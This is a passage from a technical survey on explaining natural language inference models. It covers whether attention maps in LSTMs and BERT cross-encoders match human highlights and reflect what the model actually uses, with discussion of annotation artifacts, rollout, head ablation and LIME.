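For each sentence, the model merges the weighted average of the word vectors with the sentence's final vector, then passes both results to a classifier. Each word therefore has one weight, as in Jain and Wallace's model, and no weight links a word in the premise to a word in the hypothesis. Information can also reach the classifier through the final vectors without passing through the attention step.

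For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues built a second map that needs no trained NLI model. It scores a word $w_i$ by adding up its similarity to the words $v_j$ of the other sentence, leaving out the set $S$ of stop words such as "the" and "is":

$$h(w_i) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{v_j \notin S} \text{similarity}(w_i, v_j)\Big)$$

The similarity is the cosine between the two word vectors, and $\sigma$ rescales each sentence's scores to between 0 and 1. For "Two men on bicycles competing in a race" and "People are riding bikes", "bicycles" should score high because it is similar to "riding" and "bikes". They evaluated only entailment pairs, where words with similar meanings are a natural explanation, and consider the heuristic unsuitable for neutral pairs.

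The heuristic's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.52 with the human highlights. That is fair for such a simple method, especially since it gives identical words the highest possible similarity, while the instructions discouraged annotators from highlighting repeated words. Part of the agreement probably comes from word types alone, because the heuristic ignores stop words and annotators mostly chose content words.

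Comparing continuous scores with yes-or-no highlights requires a threshold above which a word counts as marked. For every threshold, a ROC curve plots the share of target words (here, the highlighted ones) that are marked against the share of other words that are marked. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen target word scores higher than a randomly chosen other word, so 0.5 is chance. Nguyen and colleagues report a good match between the heuristic and the highlights on this curve, but they give areas only for the reverse comparison, in which the heuristic defines the target words. With a heuristic cut-off of 0.7, the area was 0.65 for the human highlights and 0.56 for the model's attention. The highlights matched the heuristic better than the model's attention did at 85% of the cut-offs.

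The model put most of its attention weight on determiners, punctuation and other tokens that mean little to a reader, and tended to put little on nouns, verbs and adjectives. The map is therefore implausible, but not necessarily unfaithful, because the vector at a punctuation mark may summarise the words around it.

Nguyen and colleagues also correlated the heuristic with the highlights inside each sentence. Most of these correlations were not significant, and they conclude that the two maps are unrelated at this level. That doesn't follow, because a correlation over so few words must be large to be significant. With 14 words, a Pearson correlation must reach about 0.53 to be significant at the 5% level, and with 8 words about 0.71. If the true correlation were 0.52 in every sentence, most of the results would still not be significant.

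### Predicting the highlighted words

*Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (Thorne et al., 2019) tried to predict which words people had highlighted. It compared an attention-based method with LIME, which removes random words from the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. The attention-based method uses multiple-instance learning, in which each training label applies to a whole group, here the words of a sentence pair, and the method must identify which members are responsible for it. The method marks words whose attention weights exceed a threshold. It was orders of magnitude faster than LIME, which reruns the model for every altered input, but less accurate.

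*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) lists its own BERT results alongside the scores of Thorne and colleagues and those of a perturbation method by Kim, Jang and Allan (2020). Precision is the percentage of words marked by the method that people had highlighted, recall is the percentage of highlighted words that the method marked, and F1 combines the two.

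| Method | Premise F1 | Hypothesis precision | Hypothesis recall | Hypothesis F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM attention with a threshold | 22.2 | 53.4 | 63.0 | 57.8 |
| LIME | 53.7 | 57.0 | 66.9 | 61.6 |
| Tagger trained on the highlights | 55.7 | 81.2 | 54.8 | 65.4 |
| Kim, Jang and Allan | 60.9 | 49.2 | 100.0 | 66.0 |
| BERT attention, ordinary training | 0.0 | 43.3 | 58.7 | 49.8 |
| BERT attention, trained on human explanations | 56.9 | 61.5 | 79.0 | 69.1 |

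The hypothesis F1 is easy to inflate by marking too many words. The method of Kim, Jang and Allan finds every highlighted word in the hypothesis, but half the words it marks are wrong. Marking the entire hypothesis would also give a recall of 100%. The method's F1 is still higher than that of LIME or the trained tagger, so a lead of a few points on this measure doesn't mean much.

The methods differ more on the premise, where LIME scores 53.7 and the LSTM's attention only 22.2. Ordinary BERT attention, measured from the marker at the start of the input, almost never selects a highlighted premise word.

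### Training attention towards human choices

If attention doesn't match the highlights by itself, one can train it to. Stacey and colleagues did this with BERT on about 550,000 SNLI pairs. In one of them, the premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera", the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed", and the annotator wrote that a dog can't be sleeping while he swims. The explanation shares four content words with the pair: "dog" and "swims" in the premise, "dog" and "sleeping" in the hypothesis. Each gets a target weight $d_i$ of 0.25, and all other tokens get 0. A BERT layer has several sets of attention weights, called heads. With $a_{hi}$ for the weight from the start marker to token $i$ in head $h$, and $H$ for the number of supervised heads, training minimises

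$$\text{Loss} = \text{Loss}_{\text{NLI}} + \frac{\lambda}{H} \sum_{h} \sum_{i} (a_{hi} - d_i)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the match with people counts relative to the correct label. The best results came from averaging targets based on the written explanations with targets based on the highlights, and from supervising only three of the twelve heads in the final layer. For neutral pairs with no premise highlights, they used the written explanation alone. At test time, the model receives only the two sentences.

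As a control, they also trained a model on targets shuffled among the words of each sentence. The table gives accuracy in per cent. SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that a classifier without access to the premise gets wrong, HANS contains pairs designed to defeat simple syntactic rules of thumb, and ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to mislead models.

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Human targets | Shuffled targets |
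|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| MultiNLI | 72.4 | 73.3 | 71.4 |
| HANS | 56.8 | 58.4 | – |
| ANLI | 31.8 | 31.4 | – |

The gains are small. On SNLI, the model gets about 40 more answers right in 10,000, and with the stronger model DeBERTa, accuracy rose only from 92.6% to 92.7%. But the BERT figures are averages over 25 training runs. Shuffled targets made the model worse, so the benefit depends on which words are given more weight in the targets. Robustness improved on every outside test set except ANLI, where both models do worse than guessing.

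Supervision also shifted attention from the hypothesis to the premise. In ordinary BERT, the premise and the marker after it received 23% of the start marker's attention in the final layer. When Stacey and colleagues supervised all twelve heads, the share rose to 51%. They suggest this shift may explain the gain on SNLI-hard, where the hypothesis alone is misleading.

Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, got a less favourable result with a BiLSTM. They tried three additions to the training loss: a penalty for evenly spread weights, a target based on the word-similarity heuristic, and a target based on human highlights. On e-SNLI, all three could bring the attention map closer to the highlights. The human target lowered classification performance, but the heuristic target did not. The researchers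 attribute the drop to the annotation instructions.

The penalty for spread-out attention weights had to stay weak because a stronger one lowered the F-score on e-SNLI from 0.815 to about 0.793 and made the maps too sparse. For the hypothesis "Two children are on a rug", the only shaded words were "rug" in the hypothesis and "with" in the premise. That map is easy to read, but a person would not give "with" as a reason.

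The difference in architecture may explain why human targets helped BERT and hurt the BiLSTM. In this BiLSTM, the classifier receives only the two weighted averages, so lowering a word's weight removes some of its information. BERT can still use the word through the nine unsupervised heads in its final layer and through its eleven earlier layers. Neither paper tests this explanation.

The number of layers mattered more than any of the three additions. When Nguyen and colleagues used three or five BiLSTM layers instead of one, classification improved but the attention maps agreed less with the words people highlighted, regardless of how the attention was trained. In preliminary experiments with BERT-like models, they saw "little hope" of finding a single layer or head with plausible weights. The results of Stacey and colleagues are compatible with this, because their models' attention heads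 agreed with people's highlights only after training.

### Why a trained match may not be faithful

BERT's unsupervised heads help it keep its accuracy, but they also weaken the case for reading its supervised heads as an explanation. The training loss rewards attention that matches the words people highlight, so the three supervised heads can learn to mark those words while the rest of the network predicts the label in some other way. The better accuracy is evidence that supervision changed how the model works, but Stacey and colleagues evaluated only accuracy and agreement with people. They did not test whether the model's predictions depend on the words its attention marks.

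Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, tested both properties, though on single sentences rather than pairs. Their LSTM determines the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence, as in "I respect my collaborator", and they trained it to attend to the words that annotators had marked as the reason. To measure faithfulness, they masked one word at a time and found the word whose masking lowered the model's confidence most. They then counted how many words had larger attention weights than that word.

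On a dataset about whether one thing helps or harms another, training reduced this number from 8.5 to 2.0 for correct predictions, and attention became both more plausible and more faithful. On a second dataset, with opinions from news articles, people also preferred the trained maps, judging 93% of them sensible, against 88% of the untrained ones. But one had to check 17 words on average to find the most influential one. The words ranked above it held 69% of the attention weight, compared with about 50% for a random ranking, so the maps people preferred pointed away from the word that mattered most to the model.

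Zhong and colleagues suspect that the length of the annotations explains the difference. The marked phrases averaged fewer than two words in the first dataset and more than four in the second, where they included words the model may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". e-SNLI, with roughly four highlighted words per pair, is closer to the second dataset. The comparison is loose because those words are spread over two sentences, but it gives no reason to assume that supervised attention in NLI is faithful.

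### When the hypothesis gives the label away

An attention map can match the words people highlight and still not show the cue that determined the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* calls the patterns that crowdworkers leave in the hypotheses they write "annotation artifacts". These patterns let a simple text classifier get about 67% of the SNLI labels right without the premise.

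Some of these cues are single words, such as "nobody" for contradiction or "because" for neutral, but no single word is very frequent. Another cue is the length of the hypothesis. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI have a median of 9 tokens because workers added details, while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer. An attention map has no cell for sentence length, so it can't display this cue even if the model relies on it.

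To estimate how much models benefit from clues in the hypothesis, the paper calls a test pair easy if a classifier given only the hypothesis labels it correctly, and hard otherwise. The decomposable attention model scored 92.4% on easy SNLI pairs and 69.4% on hard ones, while ESIM scored 92.6% and 71.3%. Both models, which are standard sources of attention maps, were therefore much less accurate on hard pairs. An easy pair can still require real inference, such as from "dog" to "animal", so the gap doesn't show which pairs a model solved by shortcut.

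Nguyen and colleagues think the artifacts help separate plausibility from faithfulness, because if a model relies on artifacts, a faithful map should look implausible to anyone who doesn't know about them. This reasoning holds for cues that people would never highlight, but not for neutral pairs in e-SNLI. Annotators could highlight only hypothesis words in those pairs, and the typical artifact is an added detail, such as "to catch a stick", so a model that ignored the premise completely could match the human highlights well.

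Newer models still benefit from such cues, though less than the older ones. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and GPT-4o on samples of 276 easy and 285 hard SNLI pairs. RoBERTa scored 98.9% on the easy pairs and 83.1% on the hard ones, and GPT-4o scored 96.3% and 85.6%. When they replaced every premise with "Something is happening", RoBERTa still gave the original label for 51.4% of the easy pairs, but for only 28.1% of the hard ones. A model that uses the same cues as the classifier will tend to make the same mistakes, which helps explain why the score on the hard pairs fell below one third.

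The problem is worse when language models write the hypotheses. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses reached 86 to 96% accuracy on the resulting data, compared with 72% on SNLI. In the 133,629 training pairs with hypotheses written by GPT-4, "swimming" occurs 16,281 times, and the label is contradiction in 92% of those cases.

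*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) provides the most recent evidence, from tests of current large language models. On MultiNLI, the models kept 26 to 51% of their above-chance performance when given only the hypothesis. To rule out that the models had memorised the dataset, the study also tested them on new pairs based on Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Some of the new hypotheses imitate MultiNLI's style, and others avoid its best-known cues.

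When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all nouns, the eight models kept 50 to 75% of their above-chance performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs but 37 to 57% on the pairs without cues. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes cue words such as "not" and "never", all seven models they tested this way kept more of their performance on the pairs without cues. The two sets also differ in other ways, such as hypothesis length, but the reversal is hard to explain without the cues.

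Given the full text, each of the eight models correctly labelled at least 93% of the pairs without cues, so they can draw the inference when the hypothesis offers no shortcut. On an ordinary MultiNLI pair, the inference and the shortcut often lead to the same label, and a sensible attention map for that pair is compatible with both. Replacing the premise, as Ignatev and colleagues did, can help show which one the model used.

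## Attention maps in transformers that read both sentences together

Most of the attention maps described so far come from recurrent models, which compute one set of attention scores for each sentence pair. A cross-encoder such as BERT has no single map, because every layer has several attention heads and each head computes its own scores. Each layer after the first also works on the output of the previous layer, where the vector for each word already includes information from other words. A dark cell in a later layer may therefore reflect more than the two words that label it.

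### One input, 144 matrices

BERT reads "man runs outside" and "man sleeps" as one sequence of eight tokens, including a start marker and a separator after each sentence. Each token starts as a vector that encodes the word, its position and the sentence it belongs to. Every layer then updates all eight vectors.

The attention heads of a layer work side by side. A head uses learned matrices to turn each token's vector into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. To update token $i$, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens, turns the results into weights and averages the values:

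$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t} \exp(q_i^\top k_t / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of elements in a query, and $v_j$ includes the matrix that converts a head's output back to the size of the token vectors. The layer adds the outputs of its heads to the token's previous vector (a residual connection), then passes the result through a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, a classifier predicts the label from the start marker's vector. Attention is therefore the only step that moves information between tokens, and the label depends on what reaches the start marker.

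Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, divide each attention matrix into 25 blocks, one for each combination of the five parts of the input. They study rerankers, cross-encoders that score a passage's relevance to a search query, but the layout is the same for a premise and a hypothesis. Only two blocks connect the two texts, one in each direction.

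BERT-base's 144 attention matrices contain 288 of these cross-sentence blocks. For an average SNLI pair, with sentences of 14 and 8 tokens, each matrix has 625 cells, 224 of which link the two sentences. BERT-base therefore produces 32,256 cross-sentence weights for the pair, compared with 224 in ESIM.

The best-known tool for browsing these matrices is BertViz, which Jesse Vig presented in 2019. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how far one can rely on transformers, describes its three views. The head view draws lines between tokens, with thicker lines for larger weights. The model view shows all the heads in a grid, which helps users find heads with a particular function. The neuron view shows the elements of the queries and keys that produced a weight.

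Such a tool is good for finding hypotheses about what a head does, but it makes it easy to select only the maps that look sensible. If only 5% of the heads happened to link the right words in a given pair, a person looking for a sensible map would still have about seven to choose from.

One can avoid the choice by merging all the matrices. A plain average treats every head as equally important and gives the same map for all labels. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, use a formula from earlier work that multiplies each weight by its gradient before averaging:

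$$M_y = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(l,h)} \odot \max\left(0,\, \frac{\partial S(y)}{\partial A^{(l,h)}}\right)$$

$A^{(l,h)}$ is the matrix of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $S(y)$ is the score of label $y$. This gives separate maps for entailment, neutral and contradiction, and a head whose weights have no effect on a label disappears from that label's map. The maximum discards negative gradients, so word pairs that lower the label's score disappear too.

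### A position is not a word

In the first layer, the vector at "sleeps" describes that word and its place in the input. From the second layer on, it also contains information from the other tokens. A weight of 0.8 on this position in layer 10 therefore applies to everything the first nine layers have collected there, which may come largely from "runs". ESIM has the same problem because its LSTM mixes the vectors once before the attention step, whereas BERT mixes them again in every layer.

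Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, studied MiniLM, a small BERT-like reranker with 12 layers. They took passages such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" and added either a word from the query, such as "Quebec", or a related word, such as "Toronto". Using a method called path patching, they ran the model on both versions, copied one head's output from the second run into the first while holding the other heads fixed, and measured how much the relevance score changed.

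Four heads in the same late layer had by far the largest direct effect on the score. In these heads, the start marker attended to words in the query, and in one of them the attention weight on a query word correlated with the word's rarity (0.88). Heads in earlier layers had already compared the query with the passage and stored the result in the vectors of the query words. A heatmap of that late head would therefore highlight a rare word in the query, even though a word in the passage had raised the score.

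Residual connections also add the new output to the start marker's previous vector, so a map of the last layer doesn't show the information the marker received in earlier layers.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace the weights back to the input words. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $A^{(l)}$, lets each token keep half of its own vector to allow for the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

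$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)}\, \hat A^{(1)}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Here is an invented example with two layers and three tokens:

| Receiving token | Start marker | runs | sleeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| runs, layer 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
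| sleeps, layer 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Start marker, layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Start marker, rollout | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

In the second layer, the start marker puts eight times as much weight on "sleeps" as on "runs". But the first layer had already mixed a good deal of "runs" into the vector at "sleeps". Rollout calculates the share of "runs" by adding three routes: 0.55 × 0.05 through the start marker, 0.05 × 0.80 through "runs" itself and 0.40 × 0.35 through "sleeps". The total is 0.21, not far below the 0.27 for "sleeps".

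Rollout treats attention weights as the proportions in which the vectors mix. This holds only if the value vectors have similar lengths and do not cancel each other out. Rollout also ignores the feed-forward networks, and its factor of one half is chosen by convention rather than measured. Because the method does not use the label, it gives the same map for all three NLI labels.

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the layers as a network of pipes, with the attention weights as capacities, and computes how much can flow from each input word to the output. According to Mondal and Jagtap, both methods tracked the model's predictions better than raw attention did, and flow's maps were more spread out than rollout's. The examples Mondal and Jagtap reproduce are single sentences.

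### The vectors behind the weights

A head takes a weighted average of value vectors, so the effect of a weight depends on the vector it multiplies. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on a separator whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 on "sleeps", whose value vector has length 2. The separator adds a vector of length 0.08 to the output, and "sleeps" adds one of length 0.4. The heatmap shows the separator as darker, even though "sleeps" has five times the effect. Value-weighted attention corrects this by multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector.

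Direction matters as well, because vectors that point in opposite directions partly cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take both into account. They measure how far each weighted value vector reaches in the direction of the output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i^\top (a_{ij} v_j)}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, v_j)$$

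The three factors are the attention weight, the relative length of the value vector and its alignment with the output. The contributions of all tokens sum to 1, but single ones can be negative. For the separator and "sleeps", they depend on the angle between the two value vectors:

| Directions of the two value vectors | Contribution of the separator | Contribution of "sleeps" |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.17 | 0.83 |
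| At right angles | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Opposite | −0.25 | 1.25 |

A token with a negative contribution opposes the output of the attention step. It doesn't necessarily count against the predicted label, because later layers determine how that output affects the label. To compare heads, Cunningham and Cirone replace the single head's output with the combined output of all heads in the layer, so that the contributions sum to 1 over all heads and tokens together.

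They tested the scores on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each head, they ranked the tokens by their average score over all later positions. They set the value vectors of the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. These tests are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that zero out vectors inside the network instead of removing words from the text.

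On a set of maths problems, contribution weights did best in both tests, for all four models and at every removal rate. Value-weighted attention came second and did slightly better when divided by the length of the output. Raw attention came last. Adding direction improved the results most. The researchers plot the scores as curves without summary numbers, so it's hard to say how large the differences are. On question-answering tasks with LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy also held up longest when they used contribution weights to choose which tokens to remove.

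None of these models is a cross-encoder, and apart from the question-answering tasks, the inputs were running text. Cunningham and Cirone expect the method to work for models like BERT, since the formula uses only the attention mechanism, but they did not test this. The problem of mixed positions also affects this method. A large contribution from the position of "sleeps" in a deep layer can still consist mostly of information about "runs".

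### Markers and function words

In many transformers, a few tokens with little meaning, called attention sinks, receive a large share of the attention weight. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token received 71% of the weight on average but made only 14% of the contribution, according to Cunningham and Cirone. In BERT-like cross-encoders, the separators and the start marker seem to be the sinks. *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2025), a short forerunner of their 2026 paper, describes heads that attend to these tokens when the input contains nothing for them to match. The tokens then receive the leftover weight, much as the NULL word does in the decomposable attention model.

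The sinks can't always be ignored, because they sometimes affect the model's predictions. Cunningham and Cirone found that the first token's value vector tends to point away from those of the other tokens. When they shrank this vector to zero, the model's predictions got worse. They conclude that the sink suppresses the combined effect of many small weights.

This also affects how to read Cunningham and Cirone's deletion test, in which they protected sinks from removal. In a further experiment they allowed sinks to be removed, and deleting the tokens that raw attention ranked highest made the models collapse at once, while deleting those ranked highest by contribution weights did more gradual damage. They count this against attention because it ranks meaningless tokens at the top. But by the usual definition of comprehensiveness, a larger effect counts in favour of an explanation, so attention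 did better here. The models did need the sinks, but ranking them highly is of little use to someone who wants to know which words of the text mattered.

Function words such as "of" and "the" raise a similar question. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether moving attention towards them changes what language models do. They added a constant $\delta$ to the score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before the softmax:

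$$a_{ij} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \delta\, b_j\right)$$

with $b_j = 1$ for these tokens and 0 for all others. They first checked that the attention had really moved. With $\delta = 2$, the average weight on function words five tokens back rose by 16 to 24%.

Dangal and Shakya found no significant improvement in GPT-2 or LLaMA-1B. OPT-1.3B did slightly better at distances of up to 30 tokens and slightly worse beyond that, so the net change was roughly zero. LLaMA-3B did worse, but they ran it with only two random seeds. They conclude that attention weights reflect a model's processing but don't cause it, and that function words matter through the information in their vectors.

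The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. The intervention in LLaMA-1B was small, since the 24% increase raised the average weight from 0.0112 to 0.0139. Dangal and Shakya report the effects as changes in "degradation", which they define as the decline of attention with distance, and they don't define a separate measure of behaviour in their description of the experiment.

They also argue that this decline does not predict how well a model retrieves a fact from earlier in the text, but their results suggest that it might. At a distance of 80 tokens, attention had declined by 92% in GPT-2, which ranked the correct name first in 10% of the trials. The decline was 90% in LLaMA-1B, which ranked it first in 58.5%, and 82% in OPT-1.3B, which ranked it first in 84%. The model with the smallest decline did best, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

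Another of their experiments is more convincing on whether function words matter. When they replaced the prepositions before a target word in OPT-1.3B, the probability of that word fell by up to 0.095. At 16 of 21 distances, it fell more than when they replaced the same number of random content words. In GPT-2, this was true at only 7 of 20 distances. A dark cell at a preposition may therefore fairly reflect what a model uses, depending on the model.

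### Removing whole heads

Erasing weights one at a time is impractical with 144 matrices, so researchers often remove entire heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from a sentence-pair model, BERT-base trained on MultiNLI. They multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a switch $\xi_h$, which was normally 1, and removed the head by setting the switch to 0.

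Most heads could go individually with little effect on accuracy, and removing some of them even raised it. Michel and colleagues then reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. The largest loss was 0.96 percentage points, in layer 9, and none of the changes was statistically significant. To remove heads from the whole network, they ranked them by how sensitive the model's error $\mathcal{L}$ is to the switch, averaged over many examples:

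$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

They could remove about 40% of the heads, or roughly 58 of the 144, without a noticeable loss. Beyond that, accuracy dropped sharply.

If removing a head does not lower average accuracy, the head is not necessary for that accuracy, however sensible its map looks. The head may still have been active. For example, two heads may both link "runs" with "sleeps", so that either one is enough. Individual predictions can also change without affecting average accuracy, if some pairs go from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

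In the comparison by Neely and colleagues, however, replacing all of DistilBERT's attention weights with uniform ones lowered its MultiNLI score by 18 points. The models and interventions differ, but together the two results suggest that BERT-like models need attention for sentence pairs without needing most of the individual heads. Explaining a prediction with one head's map is therefore risky.

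Kadem and Zheng (2026) review this research in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and argue that intervening on attention heads provides stronger evidence than looking at maps. They overstate how many heads are dispensable, saying Michel and colleagues found that 70 to 90% of BERT's heads can be removed with minimal loss. In their original paper, Michel and colleagues reported a limit of about 40%.

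Removing attention heads to test their importance has several limitations. Setting a head's output to zero can give later layers vectors unlike any they received in training. Hase and colleagues raised the same objection to deleting words. Some researchers use the head's average output instead, which reduces the problem without solving it. Other heads may also compensate for the missing one, so a head that seems unnecessary when removed may still contribute to the intact model's predictions. When a single head has several functions, removing it can show that it matters but not why.

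### Two texts in one input: evidence from rerankers

The most detailed recent studies of how cross-encoders compare two texts are about rerankers, not NLI models. Reranking and NLI both require the model to match words across texts. But a mismatch in reranking usually makes a passage less relevant, while in NLI it can be the whole reason for a contradiction.

In 2025, Vast and colleagues blocked attention between parts of the input in MonoBERT, a reranker based on BERT. The table gives the quality of the resulting rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. The intact model scored 0.81, and a random ranking scored 0.48.

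| Blocked source of information | To the start marker | To the query | To the passage | To either separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Query | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Passage | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Either separator | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 or 0.82 | 0.81 |
| All parts at once | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Blocking the separators made practically no difference, so any weight they receive in MonoBERT's maps is a poor indicator of relevance. Surprisingly, blocking information in just one direction between the texts also caused no statistically significant drop. The score was 0.80 without information from the passage to the query and 0.79 without information from the query to the passage.

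Cross-text attention may still matter, because each test left the opposite direction open, and the start marker could still collect information from both texts and compare them. Vast and colleagues (2026) blocked all attention within and between the two texts, in every layer, for MiniLM and two sizes of MonoBERT. On data like the training data, all three models fell to the level of random rankings. This test doesn't isolate the effect of cross-text attention either, because it also stops words from taking in context from their own text.

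They then looked for heads that match words across the texts. For each query word, they took the largest attention weight from that word to any passage word, and compared the average of these weights for relevant and randomly chosen passages. All three models had heads whose cross-text weights were much larger when the passage was relevant. These heads mostly linked identical words in the earlier layers and different words with related meanings in the later layers.

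Independent evidence supports the importance of these heads in MiniLM. Vast and colleagues used gradients to rank all heads by their importance to the relevance score, and eight of the top ten were heads that Lu and colleagues had identified as matching heads by path patching. This agreement between two different methods is better evidence of where matching takes place than a sensible-looking map. However, it concerns the heads' general role and doesn't explain why a particular passage got its score.

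Other heads in MiniLM had larger cross-text weights when the passage was irrelevant, and they did not link identical words. Vast and colleagues interpret these heads as detectors of irrelevance. A dark cell between two texts can thus indicate a mismatch in a transformer, as it did for "cat" and "dog" in the match-LSTM.

The start marker's attention to itself also carried information. When Vast and colleagues set the marker's attention to every other token to zero throughout MiniLM, the model kept about 80% of its ranking performance, although no word could send anything to the marker directly. They attribute this to a leak in the setup. The leak was probably through the remaining weight, which they did not rescale to 1, so it still depended on how strongly the marker's query had matched the other tokens. In a separate test with one query and an unrelated passage, they removed all other attention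 in the model and raised this weight by hand from 0 to 1. The predicted probability of relevance rose with the weight (correlation 0.92). On a heatmap, this weight is a single cell in the marker's own row and column, and it corresponds to no word in either text.

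## Explaining predictions by masking words and word pairs

A cross-encoder has too many attention matrices for any one of them to explain a prediction, so many researchers mask part of the input instead of relying on attention weights. They run the model again and attribute the change in its output to the part they masked. This works for any model, with or without attention. The simplest methods mask single words. Others mask groups of words from both sentences or cut the links between word pairs, so their explanations are closer to an attention map.

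### Scoring one word at a time

Leave-one-out removes each word in turn and measures how much the output changes. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. If erasing a word halves that label's probability from 0.90 to 0.45, the negative log-likelihood rises from 0.11 to 0.80, a relative increase of 6.6, but halving the probability from 0.50 to 0.25 gives a relative increase of only 1.0. The scores therefore depend heavily on how confident the model was before the erasure. Li and colleagues report an average score of 104 for "masterpiece" in a BiLSTM trained on film reviews and 3.3 in a simpler recurrent network. They attribute the difference to the BiLSTM's gates, but part of it may come from the BiLSTM's greater confidence.

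Unlike attention weights, these scores can be negative, which helps explain errors. In a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance", erasing "revelatory" improved the prediction, which means the word had pushed the prediction toward the wrong label.

LIME removes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier by fitting a simple model to its behaviour near one input. LIME creates random versions $z$ of the text with some words missing and records the model's output $f(z)$ for each. It then chooses a weight for each word, collected in a vector $w$, to minimise

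$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - w^\top z'\big)^2$$

where $z'$ has a 1 for every word still present and a 0 for every missing one, and $\pi(z)$ is larger for versions closer to the original text. The user sets a limit on how many words may have a non-zero weight, and LIME explains each label separately.

A list of weighted words can show that a classifier has learned a shortcut. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' classifiers separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, almost always in the atheism group.

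LIME's weakness on sentence pairs is that it adds up the contributions of individual words. In the invented example below, the premise mentions a guitar and the hypothesis mentions a banjo. One model predicts contradiction only when both words are present, while another treats each word as separate evidence.

| Words present | Probability of contradiction, model that needs both | Probability of contradiction, model that adds them up | LIME's approximation of the model that needs both |
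|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| "guitar" only | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "banjo" only | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

If all four versions count equally, LIME gives "guitar" and "banjo" a weight of 0.40 each for both models. Its results differ only in that its linear model fits the first model badly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation, and suggest showing users how good the fit is. But a user warned about a poor fit still wouldn't know which words depend on each other.

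LIME also has trouble with the tests for single words. Hase and colleagues compared it with several other methods on six datasets, including SNLI, and gave each method the same computing budget. Only their own method, which runs several local searches in parallel for the set of words with the best score, consistently did better than trying random sets.

### Grouping words across the two sentences

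In one e-SNLI pair, the premise is "a man playing an electric guitar on stage" and the hypothesis is "a man playing banjo on the floor". The decomposable attention model correctly predicts contradiction. A method that learns a separate mask for each word ranked "man", "banjo", "guitar" and "a" highest, but this ranking doesn't show that "guitar" and "banjo" belong together.

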